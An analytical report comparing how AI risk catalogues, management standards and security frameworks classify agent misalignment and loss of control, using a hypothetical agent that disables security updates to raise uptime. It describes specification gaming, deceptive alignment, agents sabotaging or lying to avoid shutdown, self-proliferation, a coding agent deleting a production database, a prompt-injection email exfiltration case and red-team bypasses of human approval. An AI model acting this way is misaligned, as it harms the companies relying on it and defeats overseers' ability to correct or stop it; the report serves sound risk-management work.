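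IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* (2025) comes under a dimension called value alignment. It concerns agents whose actions are "not aligned with relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines and policies". This standard is broad enough that a company could reasonably apply it to an agent that breaks the company's rules on expenses. IBM lists five ways misaligned actions can occur, not all of which are misalignment in the research sense.

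Applying learned goals inappropriately to new situations is clearly a form of misalignment, known as goal misgeneralisation. In one example, an agent went to a coin's old position after researchers had moved the coin. If an agent has the right goal but can't cope with unfamiliar conditions, the problem is a lack of robustness instead.

Using an agent beyond its intended purpose isn't misalignment, because it is something people do. It isn't necessarily misuse either, because Shah and colleagues reserve that term for deliberate harm. A manager who asks a scheduling agent to rank job applicants may mean well but be wrong about what the agent can do. This would fit best under 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, in MIT's scheme.

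IBM doesn't specify what kind of bias it means by choosing tools or resources in a biased way, so the risk could fit several categories. Shah and colleagues would probably call it misalignment if the agent learned the bias in training, since they say the same of a model that learns to reject loan applicants from a minority group. Most companies would call it a fairness problem if some customers got worse service as a result, and a performance problem if the agent merely kept choosing a slow database.

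IBM's next example is an agent that develops a capacity for scheming and uses deceptive tactics to achieve its goal. This sounds like the research term "scheming", but the goal could be the agent's own or one it was given. A sales agent that lies to customers because its employer told it to sell at any cost may be hiding nothing from the employer and may be doing exactly what the employer wanted.

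The last example is an agent that compromises its values to work with another agent or tool. This is misalignment if the agent abandons a rule that its developers meant it to keep. But the other agent is part of the cause, so an MIT coder could choose either 7.1 or 7.6. If an attacker controlled the other agent, a security team would treat the case as goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do.

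Of IBM's five examples, one is clearly misalignment, one is clearly something else, and three depend on the details. None of them covers specification gaming. The uptime agent would meet IBM's general definition, because turning off security updates breaks almost any company's policy, but it doesn't match any of the five. IBM offers them only as examples, so it hasn't excluded such cases, but a company that used them as a checklist could miss one.

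Combining these problems under one heading also makes it harder to choose a safeguard. A company can prevent unsuitable uses by requiring approval before anyone gives an agent a new job, but this would do little about goal misgeneralisation. For that, the company needs to test the agent in a wider range of situations. It would do better to copy IBM's heading and give each example its own line.

Slattery and colleagues recorded something from IBM's atlas under 5.2 but nothing under 7.1, 7.2 or 7.6, probably because they reviewed the atlas before IBM added its page on misaligned actions. The atlas was not among the documents they added in December 2025, so it must have been in the repository by the previous update, in April. The misaligned actions page is dated late May 2025.

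### Eticas separates the agent from the people

Eticas divides risks by how an auditor would test them. Two risks get separate subcategories if they need different tests and share one if auditors would always test them together. Version 3.0.0 of *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, from July 2026, has 70 subcategories in 10 categories.

The Agentic AI category covers the technical risks of AI agents, including the actions of a single agent and failures among several. A separate category, Autonomy and Agency, concerns the relationship between people and AI, including overreliance, loss of skills and loss of meaningful human control.

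Suppose the uptime agent turns off the updates and nobody notices for months because the IT staff have stopped checking its work. The agent's action belongs under Agentic AI, and the staff's failure to check belongs under Autonomy and Agency. Improving the agent would not make the staff start checking again, and a company with both categories is more likely to realise that it has two problems to fix.

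Eticas's categories overlap somewhat. Under Agentic AI, it mentions agents that act too fast for people to oversee each decision, even though the result is a loss of human control. Its Reliability category includes whether a system's outputs match expected behaviour, so some misalignment could go there.

A bigger limitation for companies is that the public version leaves out Autonomy and Agency. A company relying on the public list will find technical failures of agents but no category for loss of meaningful human control. Eticas classes Autonomy and Agency as "emerging", meaning it has definitions and some links to other frameworks but needs more practical testing. Agentic AI was also classed as emerging before it became public one version later. The delay is reasonable for an auditor, who shouldn't sell a test that doesn't work yet.

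A catalogue can also publish a category for a risk without having a proven test for it. Eticas criticises other catalogues for naming risks without showing how to measure them, and supports this with a detailed example in which a model leaks personal data. It has run its full process, from test to grade, on risks in two categories, privacy and bias, but presents no comparable result for an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

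### EY's three categories

Consulting firms tend to offer executives shorter catalogues. EY's *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026) divides the risks into lack of human oversight and accountability, goal misalignment, and "amplification errors", in which interacting systems multiply each other's mistakes.

EY defines goal misalignment as an agent pursuing the wrong objectives, which is close to the research definition. Several of its examples fit the research definition: objectives that drift over time, hidden objectives, and a fraud detector that flags every transaction to maximise its detection rate. But EY also includes "secondary uses", such as giving a procurement agent the job of evaluating suppliers without checking whether its training still applies. Here the company using the agent makes the mistake, as in IBM's category of unintended use.

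Another of EY's examples is "algorithmic determinism", which means relying too heavily on an agent's rigid decisions when circumstances have changed. Such an agent may have the right objective but pursue it badly. The people relying on it are also at fault, and their error would seem to belong in EY's oversight category, which includes excessive trust in an agent's decisions.

EY overstates the case by calling all three categories unique to agentic AI. A fraud detector can exploit a bad measure of success without making plans or using tools, and people can trust a simple automated system too much. Agents make these problems more serious because they can act on a mistake before anyone checks it. EY's page is a brief introduction that also promotes its services, and it offers no evidence for dividing the risks this way.

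EY has no separate category for loss of control. Gradual loss of control is closest to its "lack of oversight" category, and a fast chain of failures between agents is closest to "amplification errors". An AI that actively resists its operators would presumably start as "goal misalignment". EY recommends that trained staff keep the ability to pause, redirect or shut down an agent, which would help in all three cases.

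### What each way of sorting hides

Sorting risks by origin, as IBM does, helps engineers find the part of a system that needs attention, but it can be hard to decide what counts as the origin. Bagehorn and colleagues place hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, under output. The statements appear there, but their cause may lie in the training data. Eticas therefore describes IBM's scheme as showing where a risk surfaces. The uptime agent's bad objective arrived as input and the damage came from an action, so neither stage fully explains what happened. Gradual dependence on AI may not begin in the model.

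Sorting by cause is better at separating misuse from misalignment. MIT's causal taxonomy can distinguish a dishonest employee who tells the agent to turn off the updates from an agent that does so to increase uptime. But the labels don't show how severe the harm is, so an AI that deletes one database and an AI that takes over a power grid could get the same labels for entity, intent and timing.

Sorting by harm makes it easier to see who could suffer and which department should prepare, but it can also hide a shared cause. If one misaligned agent leaks customer records, treats some applicants unfairly and gives false information, a catalogue organised only by harm would list these problems in three places. Three departments could then work on them separately without realising that the same agent caused them all.

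MIT describes its domain taxonomy as a classification by effects, but subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 name properties of an AI that can lead to almost any effect. This gives misalignment a visible place in the catalogue, but it also means that some entries fit two subdomains. An entry about a misaligned agent that leaks data fits both 7.1 and the privacy subdomain, and the coders have to choose one. The 7% share for misalignment therefore depends partly on how often they classified such entries by the source of the risk rather than by the harm.

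## Where do AI management standards put misalignment and loss of control?

A risk catalogue gives a company a list of risks, while a management standard gives it a procedure for working out for itself what could go wrong, how much it would matter and who should deal with it. A company can therefore follow a management standard carefully and still overlook misalignment if nobody involved thinks of it.

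The best-known AI standards, from NIST and ISO, have no category for misalignment or loss of control, although each has places where a company could put them. In February 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an extension of NIST's framework that covers AI agents and includes a category for loss of control.

### NIST's four functions and seven traits

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. A company with the uptime agent would decide who is responsible for its AI systems (Govern), find out what this agent is for and what could go wrong (Map), estimate how likely and how serious each problem is (Measure), and choose how to respond (Manage). Govern continues throughout, while the company can apply the other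 three functions to each system separately.

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. Two companies could both follow the framework, and one could run the uptime agent while the other bans it. NIST advises companies to stop developing or using a system if the risk is unacceptable, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present". But it accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be much use where people can't settle how much risk to tolerate. Loss of control may well be such a case, because it isn't obvious what probability of permanently losing control of an AI a company should accept, or whether a company should be the one to decide.

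NIST also describes seven traits of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. Alignment isn't among them. Where the framework mentions aligning decisions with "intended aim and values", it is referring to decisions made by the people who design and use AI.

Misalignment could fit under several of the traits. A valid system meets the requirements for its intended use, and a reliable one performs as required without failure. The uptime agent was reliable if uptime was the only requirement. To find it invalid, the company would need a requirement to keep the server secure, which the operator forgot to write down. Checking a system against written requirements is therefore weak protection when those requirements are faulty.

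The NIST term closest to misalignment and loss of control is "safe". A safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST's practical suggestions include real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". Misalignment is one kind of deviation, and people who can no longer shut down or modify a system have lost control of it. NIST treats the ability to intervene as a safeguard but doesn't treat its loss as a separate risk. A company following this advice would check that it can shut a system down, but it might not consider what would happen if the AI interfered with the shutdown.

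### What NIST removed from its list for generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the agency's AI risk management framework to AI that produces text, images and other content, and names twelve risks. Five concern the content itself: confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; harmful bias or homogenisation; and information integrity, which includes disinformation. The others are data privacy, intellectual property, environmental impacts, information security, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "Human-AI Configuration", and "Value Chain and Component Integration", which covers parts and data from suppliers.

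None of the twelve categories is misalignment or loss of control. Human-AI Configuration comes closest to loss of control because it covers people relying too heavily on AI or deferring to it when they shouldn't. This could be an early stage of gradual loss of control, but NIST describes it as a problem in how individuals work with a system. The category also covers experts distrusting AI so much that they miss its benefits.

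NIST's twelve risks cover unintended behaviour mainly where an attacker causes it. Under information security, NIST describes prompt injection, in which someone alters the input so that the system "behaves in unintended ways". Confabulation needs no attacker, but NIST attributes it to how models predict the next word, not to a wrong goal. The uptime agent fits none of the twelve well. A company could choose information security because the server ended up exposed, but NIST's definition of that risk concerns people who use AI for attacks or attack the AI.

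The first public draft, which NIST released in April 2024 under the same title, did cover misalignment. Its definition of Human-AI Configuration included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It explained that developers or users could accidentally give a system the wrong goals or rewards. It also cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety techniques failed to stop it. The final version, released in July, omits all of this from its account of the risk.

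NIST probably removed these passages because it narrowed the profile's scope. The final version adds a sentence that limits it to risks with an existing evidence base and excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That is a reasonable ground for leaving out the risk of an AI escaping human control, but a weaker one for leaving out badly specified goals, which the draft had described as an ordinary reason for a model not to work as intended. Under the same rule, an update written today would have to consider the experiments on reward hacking and deception that researchers have published since.

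NIST also suggests an optional grouping of the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse and effects on society. It based the grouping partly on an interim edition of what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition of that report puts loss of control under malfunctions, but NIST's technical failures group includes no equivalent risk. NIST puts Human-AI Configuration in the misuse group, which therefore covers employees who innocently trust a chatbot too much as well as hackers.

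The profile recommends measures that would help against loss of control, but NIST labels them as responses to other risks. One is a protocol for deactivating a system when necessary, labelled under information security and the value chain. Another is a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, labelled under weapons, information security and information integrity. A third is to test whether "the model may misuse" weapons information or hacking capabilities. This wording describes misuse by the model itself, which is close to misalignment, although NIST describes the weapons risk in terms of malicious people. A company searching the profile by risk would find the advice on deactivation only if it looked under information security or the value chain.

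### Objectives and risk sources in the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI across an organisation, while ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk. Companies use this guidance with ISO 31000, the general risk standard. They look for risks by examining their AI-related objectives and possible sources of risk, according to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute.

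ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex on the same two subjects. *Understanding the Scope and Purpose of ISO 42001 Annex C*, from the compliance software company ISMS.online, mentions accountability, AI expertise and data quality, along with risk sources such as a complex environment and technology that isn't ready.

As in ISO 31000, the objectives are the organisation's, not the AI's. In the server case, the company would start with an objective such as security and look for anything that threatens it. It might name the complex environment as a risk source, because the agent's instructions left out the connection between reboots and security. It might also decide that the technology wasn't ready for the job. Both answers are defensible, but neither directly identifies the instruction to maximise uptime.

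Speeki, a compliance company, gives a broader list of risk sources for ISO/IEC 42001, including technical failures, model drift, misuse and inadequate human oversight. Of these, inadequate oversight is the closest to loss of control. Model drift usually means that a model performs worse as conditions change, which is closer to a lack of robustness than to misalignment.

Speeki also explains that the standard doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk. A company can rate its risks in words or numbers, as long as its approach is consistent, documented and suited to the way it uses AI. The standard separately requires an assessment of the effects of specific AI systems. A company could record misalignment in either assessment, but only if it had thought of the risk itself. An auditor could find all the documents in order without noticing that misalignment was missing.

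ISO/IEC 42001 also seems to have no close match for NIST's advice on retiring AI systems. When NIST compared its framework with the final draft of the standard, it paired its item on decommissioning with much more general guidance on operating and monitoring systems.

### NIST's work on AI agents in 2026

NIST wrote both its framework and its profile before companies were using AI agents widely. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims for agents that people can adopt with confidence, that operate securely on users' behalf, and that work with other systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts as helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source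 protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents.

The first steps were consultations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a request for information on securing agents, with comments due in March, and a concept paper on identity, with comments due in April. NIST also planned listening sessions on what prevents organisations from adopting AI.

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still treated a risk management framework for agents as work to be done. It recommends setting clear limits on an agent's authority and assessing the whole process by which the agent plans, chooses tools and changes its surroundings. The server case shows why the process matters, since anyone who looked only at the uptime figures would have thought the agent was doing an excellent job.

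The initiative's three parts do not include misalignment or loss of control. Work on security could still help, because restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do if it is misaligned. Uuk and colleagues observe that the US center focuses mainly on risks such as weapons and cybersecurity, while South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate. They recommend analysing loss of control separately from misuse, because it originates in the AI system rather than with an outside user.

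### Berkeley's category for loss of control

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile while NIST was still consulting. The center had already produced its *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025).

The new profile has seven categories of risk, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a detailed account from a marketing news site. Five have almost the same names as domains in MIT's repository, but Berkeley, unlike MIT, gives loss of control a category of its own. Speeki's *The loss of control problem* locates it in the Map function, where companies identify their risks. In PPC Land's account, it covers:

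- agents that act faster than people can monitor them or respond
- behaviour that undermines shutdown, containment or rollback (returning a system to an earlier state)
- self-proliferation, in which an agent operates independently, obtains resources and expands its influence
- self-modification, in which a model becomes able to spread and adapt by itself
- deceptive alignment, in which an agent misrepresents its abilities or intentions to pass tests.

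In one example, a scheming agent helps to draft its own safety rules and subtly promotes wording that contains loopholes.

The category combines causes with outcomes. Deceptive alignment, a form of misalignment, is an early cause, while an agent that has spread to other machines is much closer to the final outcome. An agent that is simply too fast may not be misaligned. Combining these is convenient for a team that has to contain agents, because most of what it needs is in one place. But the category covers misalignment mainly as a route to loss of control, so it is unclear where to classify a misaligned agent that is easy to stop.

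The uptime agent is one of these. PPC Land lists reward hacking among the threats the profile identifies, and reports a description of misalignment as agents pursuing undesired sub-tasks. Disabling the updates fits that description well, but the description comes from a discussion of how immature alignment research is. Reduced human oversight is under human-computer interaction, so gradual dependence on AI is separate from the more dramatic kinds of loss of control, as in MIT's repository.

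Loss of control has more guidance on safeguards than any other category. Some of the profile's requirements depend on an agent's level of autonomy, which runs from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where people only observe. At L4 and L5, a company should have an emergency shutdown mechanism, comprehensive activity logs and permissions based on the agent's role.

Oversight has three tiers. Automated systems monitor routine actions, staff review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical cases. When the stakes are lower, "guardian agents" can watch other agents. Companies should also check an agent's plans before it carries them out. If they can't follow its reasoning well enough, they should treat the agent as untrusted and keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. When several agents work together, companies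 should restrict what the agents share, separate agent traffic from other digital traffic, and avoid rewarding agents only for beating each other.

Shutdown can be partial or complete, depending on how severe the problem is. It should be automatic if, for example, an agent gains access to data outside its authorised scope. People should keep a manual shutdown method as a last resort and take steps to prevent the agent from getting around it. After a shutdown, they should find the cause before turning the agent on again.

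### Can a company fix an agent's scope in advance?

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents. But it argues that the profile's safeguards won't work as intended, because they depend on a company being able to define an agent's scope in advance and review its actions one at a time. Its author promotes a rival set of 48 safeguards, and so has an interest in finding gaps.

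Berkeley's profile recommends giving an agent no more access than it needs. This works well if the agent's job stays the same. But agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways nobody specified at the start, and the profile acknowledges that their scope can expand and contract.

Removing the uptime agent's access to the update settings would have prevented the original problem, but the agent could still ask a second agent, which maintains the server and has access, to postpone the updates. Neither agent would exceed its own permissions.

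Checkpoints have a similar weakness. The profile suggests bringing in a person after an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of API calls (requests to other software), but by then the agent may already have made the important decisions. The Stanford article would instead require human approval before sensitive actions.

The article also points out that stopping an agent doesn't stop the other agents it has given work to. An agent may also resist being shut down simply because that would interfere with its objective. The profile cites evidence of models sabotaging shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests, but according to the article, the profile doesn't explain how a kill switch would still work on an agent that does this.

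Some of this criticism is unfair to the profile PPC Land describes, which includes safeguards that apply before an agent acts, such as checking its plans and requiring human approval before it communicates with outsiders. The rival safeguards also need someone to set boundaries in advance, because they compare each proposed action with a list of approved ones. Checking every action is stricter than relying on permissions alone, but the uptime agent's request would still get through if the list allowed agents to ask each other for help.

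The objection about delegation is stronger. Berkeley's activity logs could help a company trace the other agents, but the company would have to find and stop them while they were still working. The rival set's measures for isolating agents and reversing their changes address this more directly, though the article presents no tests of them.

According to PPC Land, Berkeley's researchers concede that frameworks built around a single model may be insufficient for agents that use tools and communicate with each other. They expect agents to work too fast for direct human review, and perhaps to become more expert than the people overseeing them. They also consider many methods of measuring risk underdeveloped, particularly for deceptive alignment. A company could therefore adopt every safeguard in the profile and still have no good way to tell whether its agents were deceiving it.

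The profile also acknowledges that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI, and that companies facing competition may be tempted to spend less on it. It adds that the detailed logs can amount to continuous surveillance, which creates a privacy risk.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, a month before Berkeley's profile appeared, and updated it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

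Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and bounding risks upfront, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical safeguards and processes in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. Like NIST's four functions, these are actions, not types of risk. Loss of control is therefore not a main heading, though it is one in Berkeley's profile. All four parts could still help prevent it.

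*Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (Coletta, 2026) lists erroneous actions, bias, security breaches and system disruption as the key risks across Singapore's framework, Berkeley's and those of industry. These labels mostly describe what happens rather than why. The uptime agent's decision would count as an erroneous action and the later intrusion as a security breach, whether the cause was a bad objective or a software bug. The labels suit a business that buys an agent and can't inspect its training, but the business still has to find the cause, because fixing a bug won't correct a bad objective.

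Bounding the risks upfront involves the assumption that the Stanford article criticises. That assumption is safer for an agent that only issues small refunds than for one that can choose its own tools and delegate work.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies both to agents a company builds and to those it gets from outside suppliers, so a company that buys a misaligned agent can't assume the supplier will take all the blame.

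## Where do security frameworks put misalignment and loss of control?

Security frameworks usually describe a risk in terms of an attacker, a weakness and an asset. For example, a thief (the attacker) might use a stolen password (the weakness) to copy customer records (the asset). Defenders can try to prevent the harm at each of these points, by watching for the thief, replacing the password or encrypting the records.

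The uptime agent doesn't fit this pattern well, because no attacker made it switch off the updates. An analyst could call the agent itself the attacker, but it had permission for everything it did.

*Rogue agents*, a training page from the security company Snyk, gives an example that predates today's AI agents. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital left code from 2003 running on one server. The code made trades that nobody intended and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, although each trade was within the system's permissions. Snyk argues that traditional security checks who is authorised to act, but not whether an agent is still the thing people authorised. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* similarly says that accidents often come from a weakness that matches no attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS and no vulnerability on an OWASP list.

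### Goal hijack and rogue agents in the OWASP list

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with help from more than 100 experts. The ten entries cover:

- ASI01: goal hijack
- ASI02: tool misuse
- ASI03: abuse of identities and privileges
- ASI04: compromised tools, models and other outside components
- ASI05: agents that write or run unsafe code
- ASI06: false information planted in an agent's memory or context
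- ASI07: forged or altered messages between agents
- ASI08: faults that spread from one agent to others
- ASI09: abuse of people's trust in an agent
- ASI10: rogue agents

None of them has misalignment or loss of control in its title. The first and last come closest.

In a goal hijack, an attacker steers an agent towards the attacker's objectives. In the talk *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, describes a user who asks an office assistant to summarise an email thread. One message contains a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments, so the assistant sends them to the attacker. This is a conventional security risk. The agent can mistake any text it reads for an instruction, and filtering out the message would have kept it on its task.

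OWASP's ASI10 entry covers agents that have themselves become a threat, but accounts differ on whether someone must have compromised them first. Auth0 and Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) both describe only compromised agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes misaligned ones. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Rogue Agents* applies the entry even to agents that do exactly what their incentives encourage, with no attacker steering them.

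Much of the confusion comes from OWASP's wording. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the list's review board, quotes a formal definition that begins "Malicious or compromised AI agents". The uptime agent is neither malicious nor compromised, but the word "or" means a malicious agent would qualify even if nobody had compromised it.

The project's leaders also describe the entry more broadly than its definition does. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario characterise rogue agents by "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a production database without any attacker telling it to. One of Sotiropoulos's slides refers to an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and lists behavioural drift as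 a possible cause, though another slide in the same talk mentions only compromised or malicious agents.

ASI10 therefore doesn't require a prior compromise. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that an attack can start an agent's drift, but the agent is rogue because of how it behaves afterwards. If the office assistant forwards one thread because of a hidden instruction, that is a goal hijack. It also becomes a rogue agent if it later starts choosing other threads to forward by itself.

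*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures, uses a similarly broad rule. It assigns OWASP codes to 451 incidents, averaging just over two codes each. It applies ASI10 when an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, whether or not anyone compromised it. The rule also includes agents that adversaries operate. A criminal's hacking agent may be doing exactly what the criminal wants, so the number of ASI10 incidents in the registry is a poor measure of how often agents are misaligned.

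The uptime agent could go under ASI10 by this rule, but tool misuse (ASI02) fits it better. In the definition that Resilient Cyber quotes, ASI02 covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. This describes the disabled updates almost perfectly and doesn't mention an attacker, but it leaves out the bad objective that caused them.

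An earlier OWASP taxonomy had a category for misalignment itself. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* lists the taxonomy's threats, which include "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" and a separate entry for rogue agents. A company that wants a category for misalignment could use the older heading alongside the new list.

OWASP limited its list to the ten risks it considered most critical. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises the list as too narrow for a comprehensive view of AI threats and short on detail about how attacks appear in practice. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates OWASP's coverage as strongest on memory poisoning, the supply chain of tools and plugins, communication between agents, and the protection of approval workflows. Most of these are places where an outsider could interfere.

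### What least agency adds

Security teams have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving a person or program no more access than it needs. OWASP adds "least agency", which limits how much an agent can decide for itself. TechRepublic reports it as "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks".

Suppose the uptime agent needs access to the update settings to schedule reboots at night, so the company can't take that access away. Under least agency, the agent could keep its access and propose a schedule, and a person would have to approve any change. The agent would still have a bad objective but couldn't act on it alone.

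Least agency is useful here because it applies even when there is no attacker. It limits the damage from a hidden instruction, a bad objective or a mistake, without the company having to predict which one will occur. The company still has to decide which tasks are safe and bounded, and keeping a server running probably looked like one of them. Least agency also makes the agent less useful, since approving every small change may take a person as much work as making the changes.

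### The six agencies' five groups

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance that it had written with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. All six belong to countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance divides the risks of AI agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks, such as excessive access and stolen identities
- Design and configuration risks, such as permissions that the system checks only once, at startup
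- Behaviour risks
- Structural risks, which come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components
- Accountability risks, such as decisions that nobody can trace

Behaviour risks have four parts. The first is goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, which covers the case of the uptime agent. The second is deception, such as when an agent misrepresents its actions to avoid shutdown or conceals a vulnerability instead of reporting it. The third is emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour, such as when agents combine tools in ways nobody anticipated. The fourth is malicious exploitation, in which an attacker manipulates an agent through its instructions or training data.

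Only the last of the four parts needs an attacker. Grouping them makes sense for the people who monitor a company's systems, because an agent's strange behaviour may look the same to them whatever the cause. The grouping is less helpful for prevention, since a filter that removes hidden instructions from emails would do nothing about an operator who writes a careless objective.

The agencies classify "rogue agents" as a structural risk, not a behaviour risk, and they use the term more narrowly than OWASP does. They describe a single compromised agent that spreads false information or exploits other agents' trust. An agent that nobody has tampered with but that lies to avoid shutdown could be a rogue agent in OWASP's list, but it would come under deceptive behaviour in the agencies' guidance.

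Loss of control isn't one of the five groups, and its elements are spread among them. Resistance to shutdown is a behaviour risk, cascading failures are structural, and agents that work too fast for people to monitor come under accountability. The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A separate category might be unnecessary if agents were really confined in this way, because they would struggle to cause loss of control in the sense used by the *International AI Safety Report*. However, the agencies begin their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

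### The agent that deleted the firewall logs

The agencies introduce behaviour risks with a scenario that involves an attacker. An organisation uses an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access to files on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which could have contained evidence of an intrusion. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent has the necessary permissions.

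This is an odd example of an agent behaving unexpectedly, because the agent did exactly what the user wanted. Shah and colleagues would call it misuse. The agent didn't game its objective or hide anything. It acted against the organisation's intentions, which counts as misalignment if those are the standard, but its main fault was obeying someone who had no authority to give the order.

The scenario fits the agencies' own category of privilege risks at least as well. That category includes the "confused deputy", a trusted program that a user with few permissions manipulates into doing something they can't do directly. The insider couldn't delete the logs, so he got the agent to do it.

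The risk would be classified differently if an honest employee had sent the same message, meaning that the agent should archive the old entries. The agent would then have misinterpreted an ambiguous request, which the agencies include under goal misalignment. Because the message and the missing logs would be identical in both cases, an investigator would have to discover the employee's intention before choosing a category.

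The company can choose safeguards without finding out whether an insider or a misunderstanding was the cause. The agencies recommend requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, and keeping agents in areas of the network where they can't write to logs. Either measure would prevent the deletion in both cases.

Other safeguards depend more on the cause. To detect goal drift, the agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objective with an approved version before it acts. This could catch a hijacked agent, but the uptime agent would pass because its objective was flawed when approved and never changed. For specification gaming, the agencies recommend adversarial testing that includes security constraints as well as performance goals. This would be more useful here because it could have shown that the agent would give up updates for uptime.

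### Google's rogue actions

Google security researchers Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name two key risks in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*: rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for companies, defines a rogue action as an operation "not aligned with the user's intent". This includes accidents, such as those caused by a model's hallucination.

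This category covers events, so a company can use it before anyone knows the cause. The uptime agent fits easily because its operator never meant it to switch off the updates. The assistant that forwards emails on an attacker's instructions also fits easily.

The firewall case is harder to classify because Google's definition refers to the user's intent. If the insider counts as the user, the deletion aligned with his intent and wasn't a rogue action. A company using this definition would do well to have it cover the company's intent as well as the user's.

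Following Google's advice would nevertheless have stopped the insider. Google Cloud recommends that an agent pass the user's identity and permissions to every tool it uses, rather than run on an account with broad access. The insider wasn't allowed to delete the logs, so an agent with his permissions couldn't have deleted them either. The same measure would help much less with the uptime agent if its operator was allowed to change the update settings, because the agent would inherit that permission along with the bad objective.

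### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, first published in April 2025, used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people ask how each part of a system could fail and work out what would happen next. The taxonomy covered both safety and security, including failures that happen without an attacker.

The June 2026 update moved towards attacks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes:

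- compromise of the agent's supply chain
- goal hijacking
- agents that gain trust by claiming false identities or permissions
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen
- contamination of a session with misleading data
- abuse of plugins and the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's internal design

The last can happen when someone asks the agent, but Microsoft includes it because the information helps attackers. None of the seven covers an agent that pursues the wrong goal unprompted. Goal hijacking requires adversarial instructions that seem to belong to the legitimate task but redirect the agent without fully compromising it.

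The update has this emphasis because it draws on a year of work by Microsoft's red team, staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses before others do. A red team is good at finding ways to attack an agent, but it may never notice an agent that slowly goes wrong during ordinary work. The seven additions are therefore little evidence of how common misalignment is. They supplement the first version, so the safety failures it listed remain in the taxonomy.

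Some of the red team's findings still matter for loss of control. The failure it exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed. Sometimes people received so many requests that they approved them without much thought. In other cases, each step looked harmless but the sequence as a whole did not. A misaligned agent could bypass approval in the same ways, even by accident.

Microsoft recommends splitting compound actions into separate requests for approval. The insider's message would then produce one request to install a patch and another to delete the logs, and the second would be much harder to miss. Microsoft also recommends writing each request from the underlying commands, not from the agent's description of them. That would help if an attacker had manipulated the description or if the agent was hiding something.

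The four schemes would classify three of these cases roughly as follows:

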